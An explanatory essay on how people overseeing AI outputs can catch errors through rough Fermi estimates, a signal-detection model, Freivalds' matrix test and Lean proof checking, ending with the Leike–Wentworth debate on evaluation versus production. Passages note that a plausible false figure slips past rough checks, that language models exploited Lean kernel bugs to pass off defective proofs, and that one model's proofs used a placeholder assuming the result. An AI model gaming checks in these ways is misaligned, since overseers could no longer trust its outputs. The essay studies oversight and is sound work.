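# Independent estimation skills and the human oversight of AI outputs

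## What is a rough independent estimate, and why might an overseer need one?

People who use AI systems at work usually remain responsible for what the systems produce. They can check a number from an AI system by working out a rough answer themselves and seeing whether the two are close.

Suppose an AI system reports that a city of one million people has 40,000 primary-school teachers. A reader can check that figure in under a minute. About 7% of residents are of primary-school age, which gives 70,000 pupils. At one teacher per 18 pupils, the city needs about 4,000 teachers. The reported figure is ten times too high and would leave each teacher with fewer than two pupils. A reader who does not know the 7% figure can estimate it from more familiar facts. If people live to about 80 and every age is about equally common, children in the six years of primary school make up 6/80 of the population,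 or 7.5%.

The reader in this example is an overseer, the person responsible for accepting, correcting or rejecting an AI system's output. The overseer's figure of 4,000 is a rough independent estimate, which is an approximate answer reached without using the output under review. An overseer who only asks whether 40,000 sounds reasonable has not made an independent estimate. Asking the same AI system how many pupils the city has would not provide one either, because the same mistake could affect both numbers. The report's figure is too high by a factor of ten, which is called an order of magnitude.

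Fermi estimation, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, means splitting an unknown quantity into parts, guessing each part and recombining the guesses. *The use and potential of Fermi problems in the STEM disciplines* (Ärlebäck and Albarracín, 2019) reviews 91 publications on the method in teaching and reports that Fermi set his students such problems to prepare them for laboratory work. The solver gets little or no data and has to rely on existing knowledge and short chains of reasoning. One problem in the review is to estimate how many haemoglobin molecules the body makes every second, and an answer within one order of magnitude is good enough.

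The guesses can be badly wrong. Sempere's *Introduction to Fermi estimates* (2022), notes from a summer camp class, compares several of his own estimates with real figures. He put the US defence budget between $310 billion and $860 billion, and it was $715 billion. For the membership of the Chinese Communist Party, he started from a billion people, guessed that between 0.5% and 3% of them were members, and arrived at 5 to 30 million. The party has nearly 100 million. His multiplication was correct, but his guess at the share was too low. An overseer relying on that estimate would have raised a false alarm about a correct figure. Estimation therefore takes some knowledge of the subject as well as ease with numbers.

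Comparing 40,000 with 4,000 is a sanity check, a quick test of whether an answer is plausible. Passing it does not show that the answer is exactly right. If the report had put the number of teachers at 4,600, that figure could have been wrong, but the overseer's estimate would have given no reason to object to it.

Over-reliance is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, as an overseer does by copying the 40,000 into a budget. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. Others include time pressure. An overseer with ten reports to approve before lunch may pass a wrong figure even if they don't particularly trust machines.

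### Three ways to check an answer

Besides comparing the figure with an estimate, the overseer could inspect the reasoning and sources behind it. They might find, for example, that a table of school statistics cited in the report counts every teacher in the surrounding region. The overseer could also test the result directly by getting the number of teachers from the city's payroll. With computer code, a direct test means running the program on a case where the right result is known.

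*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) gives the best picture of how people mix these methods. It draws on 506 accounts, collected in 2025, in which researchers who write code each described one task they had given to an AI tool and how they had judged the result. Running the code was the most common check, reported in 52.8% of accounts. Respondents read the code in 19.4% and drew on their own knowledge or intuition in 11.1%. Only six people (1.2%) mentioned checking the mathematics by hand.

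Independent estimation looks almost irrelevant in those numbers partly because the categories hide some of it. Another 22.5% of accounts described inspecting the program's output, and a person who finds output reasonable must be comparing it with some expectation. One respondent built two small data files for which the answer was easy to work out and ran the AI's code on them, a direct test that depends on the respondent's own calculation. However, some of the people who ran the code may have learned only that it did not crash. O'Brien and colleagues could not always tell from the accounts whether a run had confirmed that the code worked or that its answer was correct. They also point out that scientists often write code to simulate things nobody can observe directly, and so do not know beforehand what a correct result should look like.

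An overseer who inspects the reasoning can still miss important errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three user studies with an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants who had a detailed list of the agent's steps, with summaries in between, missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. In the teacher example, a misplaced decimal point halfway down a long list of steps would be such an error. An overseer could miss it while reading the steps and still notice that the final number is absurd.

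Direct tests are often the most convincing, and some need no estimate, but they can be slow or expensive. Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google who studies how scientists use AI, says in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that checking a prediction in the life sciences means testing it in a laboratory. A rough estimate cannot replace the experiment in such fields. At most, it can help a researcher decide which predictions are too implausible to test.

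### How strong is the claim?

The statement that overseers need to be able to estimate answers themselves can mean at least three things.

- **Estimation skill is necessary.** Someone who cannot work out a rough answer cannot catch a wrong one.
- **Estimation skill helps.** Overseers who have it catch more errors, though people without it catch some.
- **Estimation skill is needed only for some tasks and some errors.** Elsewhere, other checks do the job as well or better.

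*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics, describes the pessimistic view that a student cannot judge an integral they could never have computed, which is close to the claim of necessity. Osano thinks this depends on the question. Some checks are easy, such as substituting a proposed solution into its equation or seeing whether a probability lies between 0 and 1. Other questions, such as whether an exponential or a logistic curve better describes a growth process, take about as much competence as doing the work in the first place.

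Osano counts testing an order of magnitude among the checks that take little effort, which a student may manage without being able to produce the full result. The overseer in the teacher example could not have compiled a proper staffing report for the city, and did not need to. Requiring overseers to be able to do the whole job is therefore much more demanding than requiring them to be able to reach a rough answer, and evidence that they need the second ability does not show that they need the first. Osano is also arguing about how to teach students, drawing mainly on research on learning, and does not measure how well overseers catch errors.

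Different evidence would settle each version of the claim. The skill is not necessary if people who cannot estimate an answer can still reliably catch errors in it another way. To show that the skill helps, researchers would have to compare the share of wrong outputs flagged by people with more and less of it. They would also have to count false alarms, since a checker who rejects everything flags every wrong output. The conditional version is the easiest to believe, but it is the least useful until someone specifies which tasks and errors it covers.

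### Having the skill, using it and acting on the result

An overseer who can produce the estimate of 4,000 may never do so, and one who does may still accept the 40,000. Overseers catch a wrong figure this way only if they have the skill, use it, and act on the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of overseers can make the estimate, half of those make it on a given day, and 80% of those who see the mismatch reject the figure. The error is then caught this way 32% of the time.

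O'Brien and colleagues found signs of a gap between having a skill and using it. Respondents with more years of programming experience did not report more kinds of checks than beginners (the correlation was −0.03). One respondent said of AI-written code, "the more complicated it gets, the less I read it". Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and how sure they were that they could do the task alone. These results are suggestive at most, because respondents were recalling single episodes and years of programming are only a rough measure of skill at checking.

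An organisation can try to close that gap by making the estimate compulsory. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which proposes a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, treats human oversight as a fixed procedure. The overseer first establishes the answer independently and later recomputes quantities from the inputs. The stated reason is that people can accept fluent output and over-trust a system that appears competent. However, the protocol requires a verified answer, which takes far more work than a rough one.

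Whether an overseer can act on a mismatch depends largely on their position. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that declaring human oversight does not prove that it takes place, and that overseers need the authority to decide freely and the time to do it. It recommends looking at how often overseers reject or correct outputs, why they do so, and how long they spend on each review. A high rejection rate does not prove that oversight is good, since overseers may be rejecting correct answers.

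Because these steps are separate, numerate people who miss an AI system's errors in an experiment may have estimated too imprecisely or not estimated at all. Practice could make their estimates more precise, but it would do little for someone who does not stop to check.

### Why the question matters in late 2026

AI systems now complete long pieces of professional work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (measurements updated 20 November 2026) defines this as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

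The models did worse where success was harder to define. In one exercise, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

An overseer who redid a week-long task to check it would lose most of the benefit of delegating it. A rough estimate takes only minutes. But a week's work may contain hundreds of figures, as well as choices that can't be expressed as numbers, so the overseer has to decide what to estimate.

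Checking AI outputs already takes a good deal of working time. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Codreanu told Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter, which is more than an hour and three quarters a week for someone who saves seven hours. The scientists estimated these times themselves, and Hall notes that recruitment through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users.

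A single survey cannot show that the share is growing, and most of the evidence that it is comes from the judgement of people close to the work. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) suggests that verification may be replacing coding as the bottleneck in research projects. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, finds that these systems can often produce research before the field has a reliable way to judge it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

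*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study from OpenAI, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and within the same kind of task they did so more often when the request called for more scientific expertise. A follow-up could be a check or a request for clarification or revision, and the messages don't show anything the scientists worked out on paper or in their heads.

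## How large an error can a rough estimate catch?

An overseer who expects 4,000 teachers will notice a report of 40,000, but probably not one of 4,600. A simple model illustrates how large an error must be for a rough estimate to catch it. The model's percentages follow from assumed values, not from measurements of overseers.

### A model of the check

Suppose the AI's answer is k times the true value, so k is 1 for a correct answer and 10 for an answer ten times too high. The overseer's estimate is also off by some factor. Base-10 logarithms turn these factors into distances that can be added. On this scale, a factor of ten is 1, a factor of four is 0.60 and a factor of two is 0.30.

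The model assumes that the overseer's error, in log units, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with standard deviation s. The overseer flags the answer if it differs from the estimate by more than c in either direction. Write L for log10 k, the size of the AI's error. The gap between the two numbers is then L minus the overseer's error, so it varies around L with the same standard deviation s. The chance of a flag is

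Φ((L − c)/s) + Φ((−L − c)/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. For a correct answer L is 0, and the formula gives the false-alarm rate. For a wrong answer it gives the detection rate.

With s = 0.30 and c = 0.60, the overseer's estimate is within a factor of two of the truth about 68% of the time, and the overseer objects when the AI's answer is more than four times the estimate or less than a quarter of it. False alarms occur on 2Φ(−2), or 4.6%, of correct answers. For a tenfold error, the first term is Φ(0.40/0.30) and the second is nearly zero, so the overseer catches about 91% of such errors.

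The table gives the chance that this overseer will flag an output, and the chance that a less precise overseer (s = 0.60) will, using a wider threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate.

| AI's answer | k | s = 0.30, c = 0.60 | s = 0.60, c = 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 15% too high | 1.15 | 5% | 5% |
| Kilometres labelled as miles | 1.6 | 10% | 6% |
| Doubled | 2 | 16% | 7% |
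| Ten times too high | 10 | 91% | 37% |
| Annual total given as a monthly one | 12 | 94% | 42% |
| Thousands read as millions | 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The more precise overseer flags an answer that is 15% too high barely more often than a correct one, and almost all of those flags come from error in the overseer's own estimate. A rough estimate is therefore good for catching slipped decimal points and confused units, but nearly useless for catching a budget line that is overstated but looks about right.

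The less precise overseer misses most tenfold errors because the threshold has to widen to a factor of 16. Keeping the threshold at a factor of four would catch about 75% of tenfold errors, but it would also flag 32% of correct answers.

Signal detection theory describes this trade-off. It distinguishes sensitivity, the ability to tell signal from noise, from the threshold, the amount of evidence a person demands before responding. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. In the model here, sensitivity is L/s, which is 3.3 for a tenfold error when s is 0.30 and only 1.0 for a doubling. Telling overseers to be more suspicious lowers c, so they catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. They can catch more errors without raising more false alarms only if s falls.

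### How precise are people's estimates?

Whether s = 0.30 is realistic depends mainly on what the overseer is estimating. *Calorie Estimation From Pictures of Food* reports that people who guessed calories from photographs were off by 58% on average. An s of 0.30 implies an average miss of about 65%, so these people were roughly as precise as the overseer in the model. Even within this task, the average miss varied by food, from 23% for a turkey sandwich to 241% for a green tea cake.

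People do far worse on quantities they rarely encounter. In one of the studies in *Carbon innumeracy*, students' estimates of the carbon dioxide released by burning petrol averaged less than 1% of the true value. Their estimates of the distance from Los Angeles to New York were much closer. Technical training does not guarantee accuracy. *MEttLE*, a paper on a learning environment for engineering students, found that before using the environment, five out of ten students were off by an order of magnitude on a problem about the power of an electric car.

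*Deliberation in Guesstimation* (Salikutluk and Jäkel, 2025) comes closest to testing an overseer who is checking an unfamiliar figure. Ten university students estimated six quantities that were not directly available online, such as the number of people in Dhaka who use a smartphone. They had 30 seconds for a gut answer, then eight minutes to work out a better one with a web search and a calculator. The standard deviation of their log errors was 1.53 for the gut answers and 1.59 for the considered ones.

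An s of 1.59 is a factor of 39. At that precision, an overseer who wanted to keep false alarms at 4.6% could object only when the estimate and the AI's answer differed by a factor of more than about 1,500, and would catch 9% of tenfold errors. That is probably too pessimistic for most work, since the questions were hard and a few extreme answers widened the spread. But the researchers had already corrected misread questions and typing slips where they could tell what a student had meant to do, and a working overseer who misreads a question will usually have nobody to correct it. Before those corrections, s for the considered answers was 2.25.

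In *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups*, Jayles, Escobedo and colleagues (2020) show more broadly how s varies. They asked 180 people to estimate 32 quantities and found that the spread of answers depended strongly on the kind of question. They note that an estimate three orders of magnitude out would look absurd for a celebrity's age at death but plausible for the number of stars in the universe. Someone who is good at checking staffing figures can therefore be hopeless at checking emissions figures, even though both checks draw on the same skill at arithmetic.

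Their data also cast doubt on the bell curve. The log errors fitted a Laplace distribution better, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, so very large misses are more common. This hardly matters with a threshold of a factor of four. If s stays at 0.30, the false-alarm rate rises from 4.6% to 5.9% and detection of tenfold errors stays at about 92%. The difference matters a great deal to an overseer who can tolerate only one false alarm per 1,000 correct answers. The threshold would then be about tenfold with normal errors, catching 52% of tenfold errors, but 29-fold with Laplace errors, catching 6% of them.

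### How errors combine in a Fermi estimate

A Fermi estimate multiplies several guesses together, so their log errors add. If the errors are independent, some guesses will be too high and others too low, and the errors will partly cancel. The variances (the squared standard deviations) add, so if the log error of each of n factors has a standard deviation of 0.15, the combined standard deviation is 0.15 × √n, or 0.30 for four factors.

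Each guess is typically off by a factor of 1.4, and the product by a factor of two. If all four guesses missed by 1.4 in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of four. Splitting the problem helps an overseer who knows the parts much better than the whole. Someone whose direct guess at the total had s = 0.60 would halve that to 0.30 by using four parts, each with s = 0.15. Using more parts of the same quality would increase the error again, to 0.45 with nine parts.

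The cancellation depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the overseer takes all four guesses from the same outdated handbook. If r is the correlation between any two of the errors, the combined standard deviation becomes

0.15 × √(4 × (1 + 3r)).

It is 0.47 at r = 0.5 and 0.60 at r = 1, where the right-hand column of the table applies. Division is an exception, because errors in the same direction tend to cancel. An overseer who underestimates both the number of pupils and the number of pupils per teacher by 20% still gets the right number of teachers.

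A consistent bias shifts the estimate in one direction instead of spreading it out. If each of the four guesses tends to be too low by 0.15 log10 units, the product tends to be too low by a factor of four. With s = 0.30 and c = 0.60, the overseer would then flag half of all correct answers. They would catch almost every answer ten times too high, but only 25% of those ten times too low.

People tend to underestimate large numbers. *Crowd control* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found that the median log estimate was about 0.9 times the log of the true value. For a true value of one million, that means a typical estimate of about 250,000, which happens to be the same factor of four. These were direct guesses, and working through a problem may remove much of the underestimation. The gut answers in Salikutluk and Jäkel's experiment were too low by an average of 0.81 log units, a factor of about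 6.5. After deliberation, the average error was −0.07, or about 15% too low. The students' eight minutes of work reduced the underestimation much more than the spread of their errors.

An overseer who averages several of their own estimates removes only the part of the error that changes from one attempt to the next. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this part and the part that stays the same in 2.51 million answers that 15 AI models gave to 529 Fermi questions. Averaging 30 answers from the same model typically reduced its error by 1.7%. If the answers to each question had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. About 90% of the variation in error came from an error shared by all of a model's answers to the same question.

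Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. An overseer who asks a second AI system for an estimate may therefore get much the same error as in the first. The models in the study were small by current standards, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so their accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate leading systems are. The experiment did not test whether larger models share errors to the same degree.

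### What happens if the overseer sees the answer first?

The calculations so far assume that the AI's answer does not influence the overseer's estimate. Anchoring violates this assumption because it pulls a person's estimate toward a number they have already seen.

Suppose the estimate moves halfway towards the AI's answer in log units, which halves the gap between them. If the overseer still objects only to gaps above 0.60, the original gap now has to exceed 1.20. The chance of detecting a tenfold error falls from 91% to Φ((1 − 1.20)/0.30), or about 25%. For example, an overseer who would have estimated 4,000 without seeing the AI's answer of 40,000 now estimates about 12,600, which is close enough to 40,000 that they don't object.

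False alarms also fall, to fewer than one in 10,000 correct answers. The overseer therefore rarely disagrees with the AI, and might take that as a sign that the AI is reliable.

Halving every gap has the same effect as widening the threshold from a factor of four to a factor of 16, and it leaves sensitivity unchanged. An overseer who knew that the pull was exactly half could set c at 0.30 and restore 91% detection with 4.6% false alarms. But people don't know how far a number has moved their estimates, and the distance varies. Software design can have a related effect. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), the way an AI system presents its output can change how much evidence users demand, and measures of accuracy or of agreement with the AI don't reveal the change.

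Experiments give some support to the assumption of a halfway pull, at least for modest gaps. *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* reports final estimates about halfway between people's initial estimates and the anchor. However, the effect levelled off as the anchor's distance from the initial estimate rose from 60% to 80%, and a tenfold error is much further away than that.

Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*, studied larger gaps between people's own estimates and the numbers they were shown. Participants gave an estimate, saw a number based on other people's answers, and then estimated again. The median weight they gave that number was 0.34 in log units. With that weight, the model gives a detection rate of 62% for tenfold errors. On average, participants gave more weight to a number the further it was from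 their own, up to a gap of about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

These findings have different implications for the errors that matter most. If the pull on people's estimates levels off as numbers get more distant, an absurd answer will still look absurd to someone who has seen it. But if people give more weight to distant numbers, a larger error will shift their estimates more and be harder to notice. Neither experiment settles the question for overseers, since the numbers in the 2017 study came from other people and participants had already committed to an estimate.

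Moving towards a number can also make the final estimate more accurate. In the 2020 experiment, Jayles and colleagues secretly mixed false numbers into what participants saw, and estimates often still improved, because people had started too low and seeing numbers that were too high raised their estimates closer to the truth. An overseer who blends their own figure with that of a mostly accurate AI will usually get closer to the truth too. But the blended figure is a poor check on the AI, because part of it came from the AI.

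### How often is a flag right?

The share of flags that are right depends on how common errors are among the outputs (the base rate), so a detection rate of 91% does not mean that 91% of flags are right.

Suppose an overseer with s = 0.30 and c = 0.60 checks 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are ten times too high and the rest are correct. The overseer flags 182 of the 200 wrong answers and 4.6% of the 9,800 correct ones, or about 446. Of the 628 flags, 29% are on wrong answers.

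If the AI improves until only one output in 1,000 contains a tenfold error, then in 10,000 outputs the overseer flags nine of the ten wrong answers and about 455 correct ones. Only about 2% of the flagged answers are wrong. The overseer's skill hasn't changed, but disagreement is now weaker evidence against the AI because the AI is much less likely to be wrong.

An overseer should therefore investigate flagged answers. Replacing every one with the overseer's own estimate would spoil 455 correct answers to fix nine wrong ones, and the fixes would only be approximate. A sensible next step is to check the units, trace the figure to its source, or redo the estimate from different facts.

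The size of the gap helps the overseer decide which flags deserve the most effort. If 2% of outputs contain errors, a 4.5-fold gap, just over the threshold, means about a 10% chance that the AI's answer is ten times too high. For a tenfold gap, the chance is about 84%, but it falls to about 21% if only one output in 1,000 contains an error. These chances would be lower if the overseer's errors had fatter tails, because more of the large gaps would then come from the overseer's errors.

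The best threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard calculation, which combines the frequency of errors, the sensitivity of the check and the value or harm of each outcome. Suppose that missing a tenfold overstatement is 50 times as bad as investigating a correct answer. If 2% of outputs contain such an error, the overseer should object when the AI's answer is more than about three times their own, and will catch 95% of the errors. If only one output in 1,000 does, the best threshold rises to about six times, and the overseer will catch 78%.

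So an overseer who responds sensibly to a better AI will let a larger share of its remaining errors through. But the total number missed in every 10,000 outputs falls, from about nine of 200 errors to about two of ten. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI and similarly concludes that a general tendency to accept the advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person.

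### What the model leaves out

The model covers a single number with a single true value. A rough estimate cannot catch the many other kinds of error in AI outputs, such as a misquoted contract, a faulty argument or a recommendation that ignores the client's instructions.

Omissions are harder to catch than their importance would suggest. If a cost forecast leaves out insurance, which is 15% of the total, the forecast is off by too little for a rough estimate to expose the error. A missing item leaves no figure to compare with an estimate, but an overseer with a list of expected cost items would see the gap at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, examines whether overseers have access to the relevant cues, as well as whether they can detect them.

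The model also assumes that the size of an error is unrelated to the check. A person or system trying to get a false figure past the overseer could choose a plausible one. With s = 0.30 and c = 0.60, the overseer would accept a figure three times too high about 66% of the time, and one 50% too high more than 90% of the time. The same could happen without intent to deceive if developers or users kept rejecting outputs with absurd numbers and left plausible errors in place.

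False alarms also accumulate in long documents. An overseer who checked 100 correct figures at a false-alarm rate of 4.6% would flag four or five on average, and would have less than a 1% chance of flagging none if the errors in the estimates were independent. Few overseers will estimate 100 figures, though, and the model does not help them choose which ones to check.

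## Can an answer be checked by someone who could not produce it?

An overseer can sometimes detect a wrong answer without any idea of how large the right one should be. Casting out nines, a very old way to check arithmetic, compares the remainders that numbers leave when divided by nine. These are easy to find because a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits.

Suppose an AI system multiplies 47 by 86, and an overseer checks the answer by adding the digits of each number until one digit remains. This reduces 47 to 11 and then to 2, and 86 to 14 and then to 5. Since 2 × 5 = 10, which reduces to 1, the right answer must also reduce to 1, as 4,042 does. A wrong answer of 4,142 reduces to 2, so the overseer can reject it. But 40,420 reduces to 1 and passes, although it is ten times the correct answer.

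A rough estimate does the reverse. Rounding gives 50 × 90 = 4,500, which is far enough from 40,420 to expose that error but too close to 4,142 to expose that one. If the AI swaps two digits and answers 4,402, both checks miss it. Comparing remainders after division by eleven would catch all three wrong answers, though it misses some other errors. A wrong answer picked at random has about a one in nine chance of passing the check with nines, and about a one in 99 chance of passing the checks with both nines and elevens.

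So people can catch a wrong answer without an estimate, at least in multiplication. But the example is limited, because anyone who can cast out nines could probably multiply 47 by 86 with a pencil, and the check cannot show that 47 and 86 were the right numbers to multiply.

### Freivalds' test

Checking becomes more useful when the calculation is too long to repeat. Multiplying two n × n matrices (grids of numbers) in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications, or a billion for n = 1,000. In *Lecture 13*, Rao (2023) explains a way to test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B with much less computation. The test is named after the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds.

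1. Choose a column r of n numbers, each of them 0 or 1 at random.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two final columns differ, C is wrong. If they match, C passes.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but an AI system gives the last number as 13. With r = (0, 1), step 2 gives (6, 12) and step 3 gives (6, 13), which exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), both steps give (4, 10), and the wrong answer passes. Two of the four possible choices of r expose the error.

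A correct C always passes, and a wrong one passes at most half the time. To see why, let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D contains at least one nonzero number d. Suppose every entry of r is fixed except the one that multiplies d. Multiplied by r, the row of D that contains d gives some total if that entry is 0, and that total plus d if it is 1. These two results differ, so at most one can be zero, and the error can stay hidden for at most one of the two choices.

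Each round takes about 3n² multiplications, or three million when n is 1,000. Twenty rounds take 60 million, about a seventeenth of the work of multiplying the matrices. A wrong answer has at most a 1/2²⁰ chance of passing all twenty, or about one in a million. This holds even if only one of the million numbers in C is wrong by a tiny amount, an error that no rough estimate could catch. It also holds if someone chose the error to deceive the checker, provided they could not predict r.

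How much work the test saves depends on the task. *Maverick* (2026), which covers language-model calculations that a user hands over to someone else's computer, notes that the test saves nothing when multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers. Checking that answer takes about as many steps as working it out.

### Machine-checked proofs

A long proof is much harder to judge, since one gap can make it invalid. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, automates most of the checking. The author writes the claim and the proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before it.

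OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a recent example. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a flow that starts smoothly could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents working together proved that it can, about 88 hours after the first agents started work. Putting the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

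An overseer who could never have found this proof can therefore rely on it without following it, but still has to read the claim. The agents proved that a fluid at rest can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it, which is one of the versions that the official prize problem allows. If the force did not have to be smooth, anyone could produce infinite speeds by applying an infinite force, and Lean would accept a correct proof of a worthless statement.

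*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses that the kernel checks only the proof, so people have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. *Lean Atlas* (2026) gives an example of a very simple mismatch, in which an AI system is asked to formalise 3/2 = 1.5. If the system doesn't specify the kind of number, Lean treats 3 and 2 as whole numbers, and the system can end up proving that 3/2 = 1. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that tries to prove Fermat's last theorem but wrongly allows zero. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. With zero allowed, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and the AI could produce a certified proof that the theorem is false.

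*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that a statement can also be true but empty because nothing could meet its conditions. The same survey describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs by one AI model because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. A checker can search for that placeholder automatically, but noticing an impossible condition requires understanding the subject.

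One test suggests that such mismatches were common early in 2026. In *From 67% to 97%*, the GitHub user igorrivin (2026) gave 823 problems from a classic textbook to Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs. Aristotle produced a complete, machine-checked proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the problem in the book. This is one person's test of one system, and newer systems may do better. But an overseer who checked only whether Lean accepted the proof would have missed nearly all the mismatches.

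*AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that survived several rounds of review by the AI that was trying to prove them. The AI kept leaving gaps in its proofs and proposing more drastic rewrites. A person finally discovered that the statements were false by constructing counterexamples. Testing a specific case is close to making a rough estimate, since in both the checker works something out without relying on the answer under review.

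Reading the formal statement is much less work than reading the proof, because the statement is usually far shorter. *AIProver* (2026) tells its AI agent to go through the original theorem clause by clause and find the part of the formal statement that expresses each one. The agent must then check the formal statement for anything the original does not ask for, such as an extra assumption. A person who can read Lean could follow the same procedure.

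Lean itself can also have bugs. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) reports that language models have found some in its kernel that let them pass off defective proofs as correct. A reader commenting on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post about the result, thought such bugs were rare and that a wrongly written statement was the more likely failure.

### The dispute over evaluating and producing

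Researchers who work on controlling advanced AI disagree about how far these examples generalise. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that in many fields, evaluating work is easier than producing it. If so, people could leave most AI safety research to AI systems and concentrate on judging the results.

Some of his evidence comes from computer science. Most computer scientists believe that P is not equal to NP, which would mean that for many problems finding a solution is much harder than checking one. He also gives everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match, buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and companies judge their employees' work in far less time than the work took.

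Leike's most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. In an experiment that sent the same papers to two committees, the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But the conference rejects most papers, so two committees that each accepted a random quarter would still agree 62.5% of the time. The committees could also agree and both be wrong. The experiment shows that a short review contains some information about what the conference values, but it doesn't show that reviewers find the errors.

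The argument from computer science has a similar weakness. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so an overseer can learn little from this definition about how many work tasks fit it.

Leike also gives exceptions. Signing your name is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. Evaluation can be much harder when someone has deliberately hidden a flaw. If an overseer cannot run a program because they suspect it is dangerous, writing a new one might be easier than finding the flaw.

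John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, thinks hidden flaws are normal. Wentworth (2024), *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, sets out his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, whom he takes to believe that checking is generally easy. Wentworth expects that most things in his house are worse than they should be in ways he hasn't noticed. A badly placed screen, for instance, can give its user a sore neck for a long time before they work out why. Companies have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't see. He expects AI safety research done by AI systems to go wrong in the same way, because the people who commission it won't know what to look for.

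Several of his examples are tasks that nobody can write a test for. A shopper who wants the best fridge for their long-term values cannot state those values precisely enough for anyone to check the choice. When a product built by 100 people fails, a worker who made one part may not be able to tell whether that part was at fault. Someone who pays a contractor to write code may find that specifying exactly what the code should do takes as much work as writing it.

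The replies to Wentworth mostly accept that such flaws exist but dispute what follows from them. One reply notes that a buyer can check that a water bottle doesn't leak without knowing how to make one. Another points out that "checking is easier than producing" differs from "checking is easy". A fridge flaw that its owner never notices contradicts only the second claim, since building a better fridge would still be harder than finding the flaw.

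Wentworth answers that delegating to a dangerous AI system fails if nobody can check even one of its essential properties. His candidates for such a property include whether the system is strategically deceiving people. A commenter replies that people can look for some kinds of deception and use what they find to estimate how likely the other kinds are. Another commenter supports Wentworth, arguing that producing something can be easier than checking it because producers can stick to methods they understand, whereas a checker has to deal with whatever someone else has done.

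Whether evaluating is easier than producing matters less to an overseer than the dispute suggests. Twelve hours of review is far less than 1,000 hours of writing, but an overseer with ten minutes still can't do it. Even if Leike is right that evaluating usually takes less effort, overseers could still miss most of the errors that matter. Wentworth's household examples don't settle the question either, because makers of ordinary goods don't give buyers the evidence they would need to check the goods, while an organisation can demand such evidence from an AI system.

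### What makes an answer easy to check

In the examples so far, the overseer needs a clear specification, which states what would count as a right answer. They also need either a short certificate, which is evidence supplied with the answer that makes it quick to confirm, or a test they can run themselves with little effort.

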